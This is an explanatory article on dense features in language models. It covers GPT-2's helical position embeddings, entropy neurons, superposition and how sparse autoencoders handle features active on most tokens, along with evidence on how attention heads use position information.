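# Dense features in language models: the position helix, entropy neurons and what they mean for sparse decompositions

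## What is a dense feature, and why does it matter whether features are sparse?

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how the network arrives at those probabilities by analyzing the numbers inside it. Much of the field assumes that these numbers represent a huge stock of features, or properties of the input, and that only a few of them apply at any one point in a text. Features for tennis, Portuguese or a particular minor politician, for example, are inactive nearly all the time because most text doesn't involve them. Researchers call such features sparse.

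Some properties are relevant to almost every word. Every word has a position in the text, and every prediction has some degree of confidence, so features that carry this information are dense. Dense features don't fit the sparse picture well, for two reasons. The usual explanation of how a model fits so many features into so few numbers depends on the features being rare, and the usual tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, favors descriptions in which few features are active at once.

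### One token's path through GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 is small enough to study in detail. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four versions. The smallest has 12 layers and represents each token (a word or fragment of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,257) with a vector of 768 numbers. It reads at most 1,024 tokens at once, a window called the context.

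Suppose "bridge" is the 37th token of the context. GPT-2 looks up a learned vector for "bridge" and a learned position vector for the 37th position, and adds the two. The model has 1,024 position vectors, which together trace out a helix.

This sum is the starting value of a running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector, so what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it. Normalisation aside, the choice of the 768 coordinate axes is therefore arbitrary. If we rotated the whole space and every weight matrix to match, the model would make the same predictions.

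Each layer has two parts. The attention heads come first, and they carry information between tokens. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token up to that point, and takes the dot product of query and key as a score. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to the current token's stream a mix of what it has read from the others, in proportion to those weights. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as

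MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

W_in has one row for each neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of its row with x, adds a bias, and passes the result through the activation function σ. In GPT-2 this is GELU, σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then multiplies the matching column of W_out by its activation and adds the result to the stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer, four for each dimension of the stream. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, rotating the neurons would change the computation. This makes a single neuron more natural to interpret than a single coordinate of the stream.

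GPT-2 normalises the vector before each of these parts and once more after the last layer. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation. In the form now usual it is

LayerNorm(x)_i = g_i (x_i − μ) / √(s² + ε) + b_i

where μ and s² are the mean and variance of the vector's own entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and g and b are learned. Several newer models, Google's Gemma 2 among them, use a simpler version, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed. RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction of the mean:

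RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

Zhang and Sennrich found that RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Both operations discard the vector's length, so doubling every entry of x leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of ε. So when a component adds a long vector in one direction, normalisation shrinks everything that points in other directions.

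At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the 768 normalised numbers into 50,257 scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). The entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures how spread out the prediction is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and about 10.8 when all 50,257 are equally likely. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83. If the logits are halved, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the entropy rises to 1.02. This changes the confidence of the prediction but not the ranking of the tokens, which is roughly what a small group of late neurons, called entropy neurons, does.

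Many newer models use rotary position encoding instead of position vectors. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls this the most common strategy. Inside each attention head, the model splits the query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are. The rotation doesn't change the vectors' lengths, and the residual stream starts with no position information.

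Two methods used in this research are principal component analysis (PCA) and ablation. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Sometimes very few directions account for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single principal component accounts for 97% of the variance of the residual stream halfway through GPT-2. Ablation means replacing a model component's activation with zero, or with its average, and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become.

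### Features as directions

The idea that a feature is a direction in the residual stream has a simple algebraic form, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out. Feature i has a direction w_i and, on a given token, a strength x_i. The vector inside the model is the sum

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + …

If the directions are perpendicular and have length one, the dot product w_i · h equals x_i, so a neuron or an attention head can read any feature with a single row of weights.

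But a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and ordinary text has far more properties worth representing. For example, the toy-models paper notes that language models had learned something about several of its authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In superposition, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own almost perpendicular direction. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, and the harm from this interference depends on how many features are active at once.

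Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Red, green and blue are arrows pointing outwards in a flat plane, 120 degrees apart. Every mixture of the three has a point in the plane, but some mixtures share a point because equal amounts of all three colours cancel. For example, a dark red made of one third red and nothing else lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If no mixture may contain more than two of the three colours, each point represents only one mixture, but the plane can no longer represent salmon or white.

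Small trained networks behave similarly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues built one that compresses a list of features into a few dimensions and is trained to reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Given two dimensions and five dense features of unequal importance, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

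For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss that training reduces has approximately the form

L ∼ Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_j · w_i)²

with I_i the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. With it, the sums change. If just one feature is active, the ReLU removes any negative interference on the rest, and a slightly negative bias b removes small positive interference as well. The trick weakens when many features are active together, because many small interferences can add up to something that no bias will filter out. That is the whole reason superposition needs sparsity.

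### An estimate of the interference

A rough calculation shows how strongly the amount of interference depends on density. Take m features with random directions of length one in d dimensions, and let each be active with probability p, independently of the others, at strength 1. Reading feature i gives

w_i · h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (w_i · w_j)

The dot product of two random unit vectors has mean zero and variance 1/d. About mp features are active at a time and their contributions are independent, so their variances add, giving the reading a noise variance of about mp/d.

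With GPT-2's 768 dimensions, 10,000 features and p = 0.005, fifty features are active on a typical token and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26. The signal is 1, so a single reading is usually right. With p = 0.5, five thousand features are active and the standard deviation is about 2.6, which is too much noise for a single reading to pick out the signal.

Interference can still cause many errors when features are sparse. A rule that counts a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds one half would be wrong about 2.5% of the nearly 10,000 absent features. That is about 250 false alarms, compared with fifty features that are really present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a readout of this kind recovers the complete set of active features, with high probability, when the number of active features is well below d divided by the logarithm of the total number of features.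 Here that quotient is about 83, so fifty is close to it. Trained networks can do better than random directions. In the toy experiments, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it.

The damaging interference comes from features that are active often and also vary in value. In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' analysis, a bias subtracts the average interference, leaving a variance proportional to p(1 − p) instead of p. At p = 0.5, this lowers the standard deviation from 2.6 to 1.8, which is still far too high. At p = 1, the standard deviation falls to zero, because a feature that is always on at the same strength adds only a constant offset, which the bias removes. Position still interferes because its value at token 37 differs from its value at token 900.

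A feature like that is better given its own dimension. Suppose we add one variable to the sparse case, with its fifty active features, and that this variable takes a different value on every token, with variance 1. If it points in a random direction among the others, it adds 1/768, or 0.0013, to the noise variance of every other reading. If the model instead reserves one dimension for the variable and represents everything else in the remaining 767, the noise variance of the other readings rises from 50/768 to 50/767. That increase is only 0.000085, about one-fifteenth as much, and the variable can also be read without noise from the other features. On the same assumptions, the two arrangements add equal noise to the other readings when the variable's variance is about 0.065, which an on-or-off feature reaches when it is active on about 7% of tokens. Real features differ in strength and do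 not point in random directions, so the 7% figure is not a prediction about GPT-2, but the argument for giving dense features their own dimensions does not depend on the exact figure.

Elhage and colleagues saw this in toy networks when they took the pentagon of five features, each active 5% of the time, and changed how often one of them occurred. The directions of the other four moved away from it as it became more frequent and closed in as it became rarer. Once it was about two and a half times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the general rule that dense features "tend to receive cleaner directions", while packing rare ones together adds less error.

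Superposition therefore leaves room for dense features, provided that there are not many of them. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), features in the toy model can all be perpendicular as long as they do not outnumber the dimensions, but beyond that they have to overlap. A model with 768 dimensions could keep a few dozen dense features perpendicular to all its other features and still have most of its dimensions left for the rest, but it could not do this for thousands.

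### Sparse autoencoders

If a model's state is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, one ought to be able to recover the set from enough examples of the sum. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that attempts this. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, it computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

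Here x is a vector from the language model, usually its residual stream at some layer, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and σ is again an activation function, though not necessarily GELU. The entries of f(x), called latents, are never negative, and there are many more of them than x has dimensions. Each latent has a row in W_enc, which determines when it is active, and a column in W_dec, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the most widely used autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 have 24,576 latents each, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream.

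With so many latents, accurate reconstruction alone would not single out one dictionary over another. The sparsity constraint has to do that. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the classic form of the loss:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The sum on the right penalises activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other designs limit the number of active latents more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets any latent below a learned threshold to zero, and is often trained with a penalty on the number of latents that remain nonzero.

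L0 is the average number of latents active per token. For its Gemma 2 experiments, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses autoencoders with 16,384 latents per layer and an L0 close to 100, so the average latent is active on about 0.6% of tokens. A latent active on half of all tokens contributes as much to L0 as about eighty average latents. The training objective penalizes such latents, yet Sun and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

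Researchers usually measure what a latent contributes by ablating it. They set it to zero in the reconstruction, pass the altered vector to the rest of the language model, and record how much the predictions worsen. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 autoencoders, removing one latent could raise perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 17%. But when they analyzed the effect of ablating the fifty most important latents, they found that most of the harm came from disturbing a balance in which latents cancelled parts of one another. A large effect may therefore reflect how the autoencoder has divided up a direction, and does not by itself show that the latent matches a feature of the model.

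Researchers hope to list every feature of a model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argued that such a list would let researchers say that certain mechanisms, such as those for deception, are absent from the model. A method that breaks dense features into pieces, or leads researchers to discard them as noise, would leave gaps in the list where the model does something on every token.

### Four things that go by the name "dense"

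Discussions of density often run together four properties that have little to do with one another.

One measure of density is how often a latent fires. This frequency is a property of the autoencoder, and it depends on the autoencoder's size, sparsity penalty and thresholds as well as on the language model. A second autoencoder trained on the same activations may give a different figure.

Another question is whether the language model represents a variable that has a value on every token, such as position or confidence. Such a variable need not produce a single dense latent. An autoencoder could in principle cover GPT-2's 1,024 positions with a hundred latents, each active over about ten consecutive positions, or about 1% of tokens. A latent can also be dense without such a variable. For example, a latent for the yes-or-no property "this token begins a new word" would be active on a large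 share of English tokens.

"Dense" also describes vectors whose entries are mostly non-zero. Papers on autoencoders use it this way when they describe turning a dense activation into a sparse code. Almost every residual stream vector is dense in this sense, whatever features are active. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens can still have a direction with 768 non-zero entries, and a rotation of the space would change those entries without affecting the model's predictions. The number of non-zero entries is therefore irrelevant to whether the features are sparse.

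The last property is recurrence across models. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal when networks trained from other random starting points contain neurons that are active on the same inputs. A neuron can recur in every model without being active on every token, so a universal neuron need not be dense. In their data, universal neurons were typically active less often than other neurons in the same layer.

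The evidence on position, confidence and autoencoders divides up accordingly:

| Evidence | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| The helix of GPT-2's position vectors | A variable that has a value on every token |
| Position neurons | The same variable, as it drives single neurons; some of these neurons also recur across models |
| Universal neurons | Recurrence across models; how often the neurons fire is a separate measurement |
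| Entropy neurons | Confidence, another variable with a value on every token |
| Frequently active latents | How often a latent fires; only further experiments can tie it to a variable in the model |

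## What shape do GPT-2's position vectors form?

GPT-2 stores its position vectors in a matrix with 768 columns and 1,024 rows, one for each place in the context, numbered from 0 to 1,023. Training sets every entry, and nothing in the architecture forces neighbouring rows to resemble each other.

Adam Yedidia ran PCA on the rows of GPT-2's position embedding matrix. In the smallest GPT-2, three directions account for about 90% of the variance, and the rows plotted along them form a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving steadily along it, like the thread of a screw. A human designer could have put the rows on a straight line by using a single column, with 0 for the first token, 1 for the second and so on, and left the other 767 columns to the tokens.

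### The ideal helix and its traces in the matrix

The formula for an ideal helix is

h(t) = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ct)

Here t is the position, r the radius, ω the angle the curve turns per token and c the distance it moves along the axis per token. The cosine and sine terms give an angle that shows how far a position is through the current turn. This angle repeats every 2π/ω tokens, so several positions share it. The term ct grows steadily and shows which turn the position is in.

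The three coordinates of this formula are directions in the 768-dimensional space, and each can be spread over many columns. With u, v and w as perpendicular vectors of length one, and m as a constant, the position vector is

p_t = m + r cos(ωt) u + r sin(ωt) v + ct w

Column k of the matrix therefore contains m_k + r(u_k cos ωt + v_k sin ωt) + ct w_k. The part in brackets is a single wave whose starting point depends on u_k and v_k. If the rows form a helix, a graph of any column against position should show a wave, a slope or a mixture of the two.

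*simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, a post that works almost entirely from the model's weights, graphs the columns with the largest entries and finds both types. Some are nearly straight lines. The others are waves that repeat every 512 tokens, half the context, with their starting points spread almost evenly. The curve therefore makes about two turns and advances roughly 0.7 degrees per token. Positions 100 and 612 have the same angle, so only the nearly straight columns distinguish them.

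The waves consist of nearly straight pieces, so they are not quite sines. This difference explains little of the variance that the three directions miss, because a sine wave of the same period accounts for 98.6% of the variance of even a perfect triangle wave.

The number of columns counted as positional depends on the cutoff. The post on layer 0 assigns about 55 columns to position. *positional encoding visualization* (2022) sorts the columns by size and finds about 200 active ones, though the second hundred are much weaker than the first. It also warns that the plot's colour scale affects the count. Both counts are consistent with Yedidia's three dimensions, because many columns can repeat the same three signals in different proportions.

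The formula also predicts how similar two rows should be. Leaving out the constant m, the dot product of rows s and t is

p_s · p_t = r² cos ω(s − t) + c²st

The cosine part depends only on the distance between the positions, and it rises and falls as that distance grows.

Before Yedidia plotted the helix, a Reddit post had pointed out that single entries trace something like a sine wave, and Lukas Finnveden had seen the periodic similarity between rows. Wang and Chen (2020) had also reported this periodic similarity in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, using cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

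Wang and Chen also tested whether a linear formula could recover the position from its vector. On held-out rows from GPT-2's first 512 positions, the formula was off by 1.03 places on average. The error was 34.14 for BERT and 6.06 for RoBERTa, two models that read text in both directions. A steady slope like ct makes this recovery possible on a helix, since a closed circle has no direction along which position keeps increasing. But the formula could use all 768 columns, so its accuracy doesn't show that the slope alone would predict position this precisely.

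### Where the real curve departs from the helix

Yedidia left position 0 out of every plot because it is always an outlier. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues found that the entries of position 0's vector have exceptionally high variance, while the variance at most other positions is constant.

In GPT-2, only position 0 acts as an attention sink, which means that attention heads give a large share of their attention to the token there, whatever it is. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to the position vector. The researchers ran the smallest GPT-2 on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long, and measured how much attention tokens in the second half gave to the first token. This averaged 56% over the layers where the sink is strong.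 It fell to 1.7% when they replaced the first position vector with the second, but stayed at 56% when they set the first token's own vector to zero and kept its position vector.

The last position, 1,023, also lies off the curve, which Yedidia could not explain. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that its vector was never properly trained. The context ends there, so during training there was no next token to score the prediction against and no later token that could attend to it. The vector would then receive no useful training signal, and Kamoda and colleagues did find unusually low variance at that position. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports the same pattern in a much smaller network without MLPs, where the position vectors form a helix, position 0 is unusual and position 1,023 lies near the origin.

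The start of the helix looks frayed in OpenAI's models. When Yedidia dropped the first 100 rows and ran PCA again, the fraying disappeared and three directions explained substantially more of the variance. The early positions therefore vary partly along directions in which later positions hardly vary. A separate PCA of those 100 rows showed that the first few positions are widely spaced in OpenAI's models, which would make them easier to distinguish.

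Yedidia compared the four GPT-2 sizes that OpenAI released with five GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained from scratch on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's training data. Eight of the nine show a clear helix, while the curve of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest, is only faintly helical. The Stanford helices are shakier and have more loops, and three directions capture less of their variance. Dropping the first 100 rows makes little difference to the Stanford helices. Retraining reproduced the general shape but not the number of turns, so the architecture alone does not determine the two turns in OpenAI's smallest model.

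### How position and token vectors share the space

GPT-2 adds the position vector to the token's vector, so the two could interfere. Gibson (2025) found in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* that they are almost perpendicular. The largest cosine similarity between any token vector and any position vector was 0.15, and it involved a "glitch token", a vocabulary entry that models handle erratically.

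This figure alone is weak evidence that training separated the two, because chance could produce a maximum like Gibson's. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. Among 51 million independent pairs, as many as there are token–position combinations, the largest would be about 0.2.

Better evidence comes from *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, which reports that the 50 or so columns most important for position overlap almost entirely with the 100 directions that matter least to the token vectors. Random placement would not produce that overlap. Yedidia likewise found that the token vectors have little of their length in the three dimensions of the helix.

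The post on layer 0 then tested the separation by deleting entries and measuring the model's prediction loss. Keeping only the 60 most important columns of the position matrix left the loss nearly unchanged. Deleting the token vectors' entries in the 30 or so columns most important for position even lowered the loss.

That improvement is surprising, because training should already have found it. The post attributes it to GPT-2 using one matrix both to look up token vectors and to compute the final scores. Entries in the position columns may help with the scores at the end while adding noise to position at the start. Training could not remove these entries from the lookup while keeping them for the scores, as the experiment did.

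GPT-2 thus comes close to reserving dimensions for position, which fits the interference argument for giving separate dimensions to a variable that takes a new value on every token. It also sets aside more dimensions than a three-dimensional curve needs. The post estimates that about 55 columns serve position, about 670 serve tokens, and about 40 carry little information about either.

A sparse autoencoder divides this curve into pieces. *understanding positional features in layer 0 saes* examines an autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on the sum of token and position vectors at the first 128 positions. Only about 50 latents track position, and most of those respond to a range of neighbouring positions. Neighbouring position vectors are so similar that a separate latent for each would add little. According to the post, labelling each latent, even accurately, misses the shape that the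 latents form together.

### Why the length of the vectors matters

Perpendicular vectors can still affect each other, because LayerNorm rescales their sum. For a token vector e and a perpendicular position vector p, the token's share of the result, apart from learned constants, is

e / |e + p| = e / √(|e|² + |p|²)

If the position vector's length, |p|, is the same at every position, the same token's part always has the same strength. At position 0 the position vector is unusually long, so the token's part shrinks more there than elsewhere.

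Gibson measured these lengths in the small, medium and large GPT-2 models and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. The remaining overlap between token and position vectors has little effect. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.15, their sum is about 7% longer than if they were perpendicular.

Because the position vectors have nearly constant length, the helix shouldn't be taken too literally. On an ideal helix centred on the origin, with radius r and a rise of c per position, a vector t positions from the middle of the context has squared length r² + c²t², so the vectors are longest at the two ends. For the lengths to stay nearly constant, the curve must rise little compared with its radius, or it must narrow towards its ends, or other parts of the vectors must make up the difference. The sphere and the helix are both approximations. The vectors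 lie near the surface of a sphere, and the helix describes the path they follow along it.

### Other models with learned position vectors

In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) compared GPT-2 with other models that learn a vector for each position, including Meta's OPT and Galactica. They averaged the cosine similarity between position vectors at each distance and looked for a periodic pattern.

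| Model | Training text | Similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Web pages | Periodic |
| OPT, 350 million parameters | General text | Periodic, much like GPT-2 |
| OPT, 125 million, 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion | General text | No clear periodic pattern |
| Galactica, 125 million and 1.3 billion | Academic papers | Periodic |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | Academic papers | Closer to a steady decline |
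| CodeParrot (GPT-2 design), 110 million | Python code | Periodic, but unlike GPT-2 |
| CodeParrot, 1.5 billion | Python code | Different from both the smaller CodeParrot and GPT-2 XL |
| Smallest GPT-2, retrained | Neuroscience articles | Weak decline to about 450 tokens, then below zero and back |

Model size alone does not explain the differences. In Galactica the periodic pattern fades in the largest model, but in OPT the second-smallest model has it and the smallest does not. The architecture is not enough to produce the pattern either, since the smallest GPT-2 lost it when researchers retrained the model on neuroscience articles, whether the text ran forwards, backwards or in shuffled order. The Stanford models kept their helices after retraining on web text, so the training data or the details of training must matter.

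These similarity curves are a looser test of shape than Yedidia's plots. Luo and Love find a periodic pattern in every size of GPT-2, including XL, where Yedidia saw hardly any helix. The two results are compatible, because a strong wave in the position vectors makes their similarity periodic even if the whole curve doesn't fit in three dimensions. A curved path can also produce a steady decline in similarity. On a circle, similarity falls throughout the first half-turn, so a model whose curve turned slowly enough would show no oscillation.

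Learned position vectors can also be much rougher. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained a model with 89 million parameters and a context of 256 tokens on simple children's stories. Neighbouring positions ended up with similar vectors, but the columns were jagged, unlike the smooth waves of a hand-designed encoding. The model differed from GPT-2 in its data, context length and amount of training, so the experiment cannot show which of these made the vectors rougher.

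Position vectors can form a simple, low-dimensional curve that isn't a helix. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) describes a bidirectional model that keeps position in a separate 48-dimensional space. The first two principal components of its learned position vectors captured 94.1% of their variance, and both varied slowly along the text. In a comparison model that learned position vectors without a separate space, the first two components captured only 23.4% and varied rapidly.

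## Why a helix, and does the model use it?

Yedidia's post, *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, left open why training would arrange positions this way, and readers proposed an answer in the comments. Many patterns in text, such as common phrases, depend on how far apart tokens are rather than where they fall, so an attention head that reads from the token one or two places back is useful throughout the text. But GPT-2's position vectors mark absolute positions, and each head has one query matrix and one key matrix for the whole context, so the same weights have to direct attention from position 40 to 39 and from position 900 to 899.

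### One rotation for every position

A circle makes this possible. Let the position vector's two circular coordinates be p_t = (cos ωt, sin ωt), with ω again the angle per token. The vector k places earlier is then

p_{t−k} = (cos ωk cos ωt + sin ωk sin ωt, cos ωk sin ωt − sin ωk cos ωt)

This is p_t rotated backwards by the angle ωk. The rotation depends on k but not on t, so a head can build it into its query matrix and leave the keys as they are. Its score for a token at position s becomes

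A cos ω(t − k − s)

where A depends on the size of the weights. Wherever the current token stands, the score peaks at s = t − k. GPT-2's curve makes about two turns, so a second peak can occur a full turn earlier. The steady component of the helix can break the tie, because a head can use it to add a score that rises with s. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* gives a similar explanation for the helix in its smaller network, but only as a presumption.

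When Yedidia asked what was wrong with a straight line, the reader who had suggested the rotation had no rigorous answer. Another reader pointed out that a line is a helix that doesn't curve. A fixed operation can shift positions on a line too, because adding one constant vector moves every point k places back.

If position enters the query and the key only along a straight line, each is a constant plus a multiple of the position. For a given current token, their dot product is then a + bs, where s is the position of the token being attended to. This score is highest at one end of the range, and since a head cannot attend to later tokens, that end is either the first token of the context or the current one. Far from the start of the context, the current token receives a share 1 − x of the attention, where x = e^(−b), and the previous token receives x(1 − x), which is never more than a quarter.

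Linear scores are useful for favouring recent tokens. A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street worked out which continuous, linear transformations of queries and keys make the score depend only on the distance between tokens. These transformations combine rotations, exponential decay or growth, and shears, which introduce polynomials of the distance. Rotary encoding uses the rotations. A shear can reproduce ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score. But that penalty alone cannot make ALiBi favour the token five places back over the one four places back.

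Curves other than a circle can also overcome this limit. For example, if the vector for position s were (s, s²), the query (2(t − k), −1) would give the score 2(t − k)s − s², which also peaks at s = t − k. One matrix with a bias can produce that query for every t. The need to attend k tokens back therefore explains why the curve would bend, but not why it would form a helix.

### Keeping the vectors short

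One reason to prefer circles is that they keep position vectors at a constant length. Along a line or a parabola, the vectors keep growing, and LayerNorm then rescales the sum of the position and token vectors. For example, if the token vector has length 1 and a perpendicular position vector has length 0.01t at position t, each further position turns their sum by about 0.01 radians at the start of the context, but by only 0.0001 radians at position 1,000. Late positions are therefore hard to tell apart, and the token's part of the normalised vector has shrunk to a tenth.

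One reader of Yedidia's post argued that position vectors therefore have to stay near the origin, which forces a long curve to bend. A straight line inside a sphere of radius r can be at most 2r long. Two turns around a circle of that radius are 4πr long, which puts neighbouring positions about six times as far apart. Another reader suggested that any pressure towards small weights during training would also favour compact curves.

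A bounded curve could still be irregular. But if the same linear operation must map each position's vector to the next without changing its length, that operation has to be a rotation, because decay shortens vectors and a shear eventually stretches them. The curve must then be a circle or a combination of circles with different periods. The straight component of the helix is an exception, but it could be part of a wave so slow that it looks nearly straight over 1,024 positions. Gibson measured nearly constant vector lengths, which is consistent with this explanation.

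### A slow circle hardly separates neighbours

The rotation argument shows what a head could compute in principle, but with a curve as slow as GPT-2's, the computation is very imprecise. On a circle with a period of 500 tokens, neighbouring vectors are 0.72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.99992. A head that targets the previous token scores it only 0.00008A above the tokens on either side. A would have to be about 12,700 for the previous token to get even 2.7 times the attention weight of each neighbour. With A = 100, attention would spread over a bell-shaped window with a standard deviation of about eight tokens, before the restriction to earlier tokens cuts off part of it.

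The original transformer's hand-designed encoding avoids this problem by including fast waves. Its sines and cosines have many periods, the shortest about 6.3 tokens, at which neighbouring positions have a cosine similarity of 0.54. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) compares this encoding with the position components that transformers learn. In the designed encoding, each position is clearly more similar to itself than to any other. The learned components vary more smoothly, concentrate on fewer directions and contain more low frequencies, which makes them poorly suited to picking out a single neighbour by similarity.

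### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

Yedidia found that 69 of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 model attend more, on average, to the previous token than to a token at any other distance. Most of these heads favour it only weakly, but head 11 of layer 4 (counting both from zero) attends almost exclusively to the previous token.

To test whether such heads rely on the position vectors, Yedidia averaged the rows of the position matrix in groups of 5 or 10, so that all positions in a group had the same vector. GPT-2's output hardly changed. When prompted to repeat "apple orange", it still gave more than 99% of the probability to "apple" or a variant of it, and when the words were swapped, it gave more than 99% to "orange". The attention patterns of head 11 in layer 4 and of two strong previous-token heads in layers 2 and 3 also stayed nearly the same. Groups of 20 did little harm either,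 but performance began to break down with groups of around 50 to 100.

Ten identical vectors contain no information about which token came last, so the experiment rules out the possibility that these heads find the previous token by rotating the original position vectors. The remaining explanation relies on heads being able to attend only to the current token and earlier ones. If an early head spreads its attention evenly, then at position t it writes an average over t + 1 tokens into the residual stream. This average usually changes with each new token, even if neighbouring position vectors are equal, and later heads can use the change to recover the order.

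Yedidia checked this by leaving the position matrix intact and preventing every fifth position from attending to the position before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted the pattern of head 11 in layer 4. The result shows that the head depends on the output of earlier attention layers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the evenly spread heads, because the intervention also disabled the previous-token heads in layers 2 and 3.

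By layer 2, the position information in the residual stream forms a different helix from the original. When Yedidia averaged this information in groups of ten just before layer 2, the early previous-token heads performed much worse. The same averaging just before layer 4 did little damage to head 11, which mainly collects the results of the earlier heads. So the early heads depend on fine position information, which they get from the updated helix.

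Head 2 of layer 2 shows how they read it. Its query points along the curve in the direction of increasing position, rather than at the previous token's place on the curve, so near the current token, later tokens score higher. The head cannot attend to tokens after the current one, and it gives a reduced score to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, so the previous token scores highest.

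On the circle with a period of 500, a query along the curve separates neighbours by about 0.0126A, treating a short stretch of the curve as a straight line. This is 160 times the difference for a query that points at the target, so the method withstands far more interference from other information in the stream. Because the head suppresses the current token, the previous token's share is no longer limited to a quarter. The method works less well when the previous token is the same word as the current one, because the head suppresses both. Yedidia observed that repeated tokens do disturb the pattern. On a pure circle, the score would also rise again for tokens far behind, with a peak 375 places back, so in a long context the head needs another signal, perhaps the steady component of the helix.

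The curve may have another local use, which is measuring the distance between two occurrences of the same token. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes a simplified version of a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use for this. Two attention heads compute the difference between the two position vectors. In the MLP that follows, each pair of neurons covers one stretch of the curve and converts the difference into a distance along it. Subtracting one neuron's activation from the other's cancels the noise they share. The mechanism needs a smooth curve that doesn't come close to crossing itself, but the curve doesn't have to be a helix.

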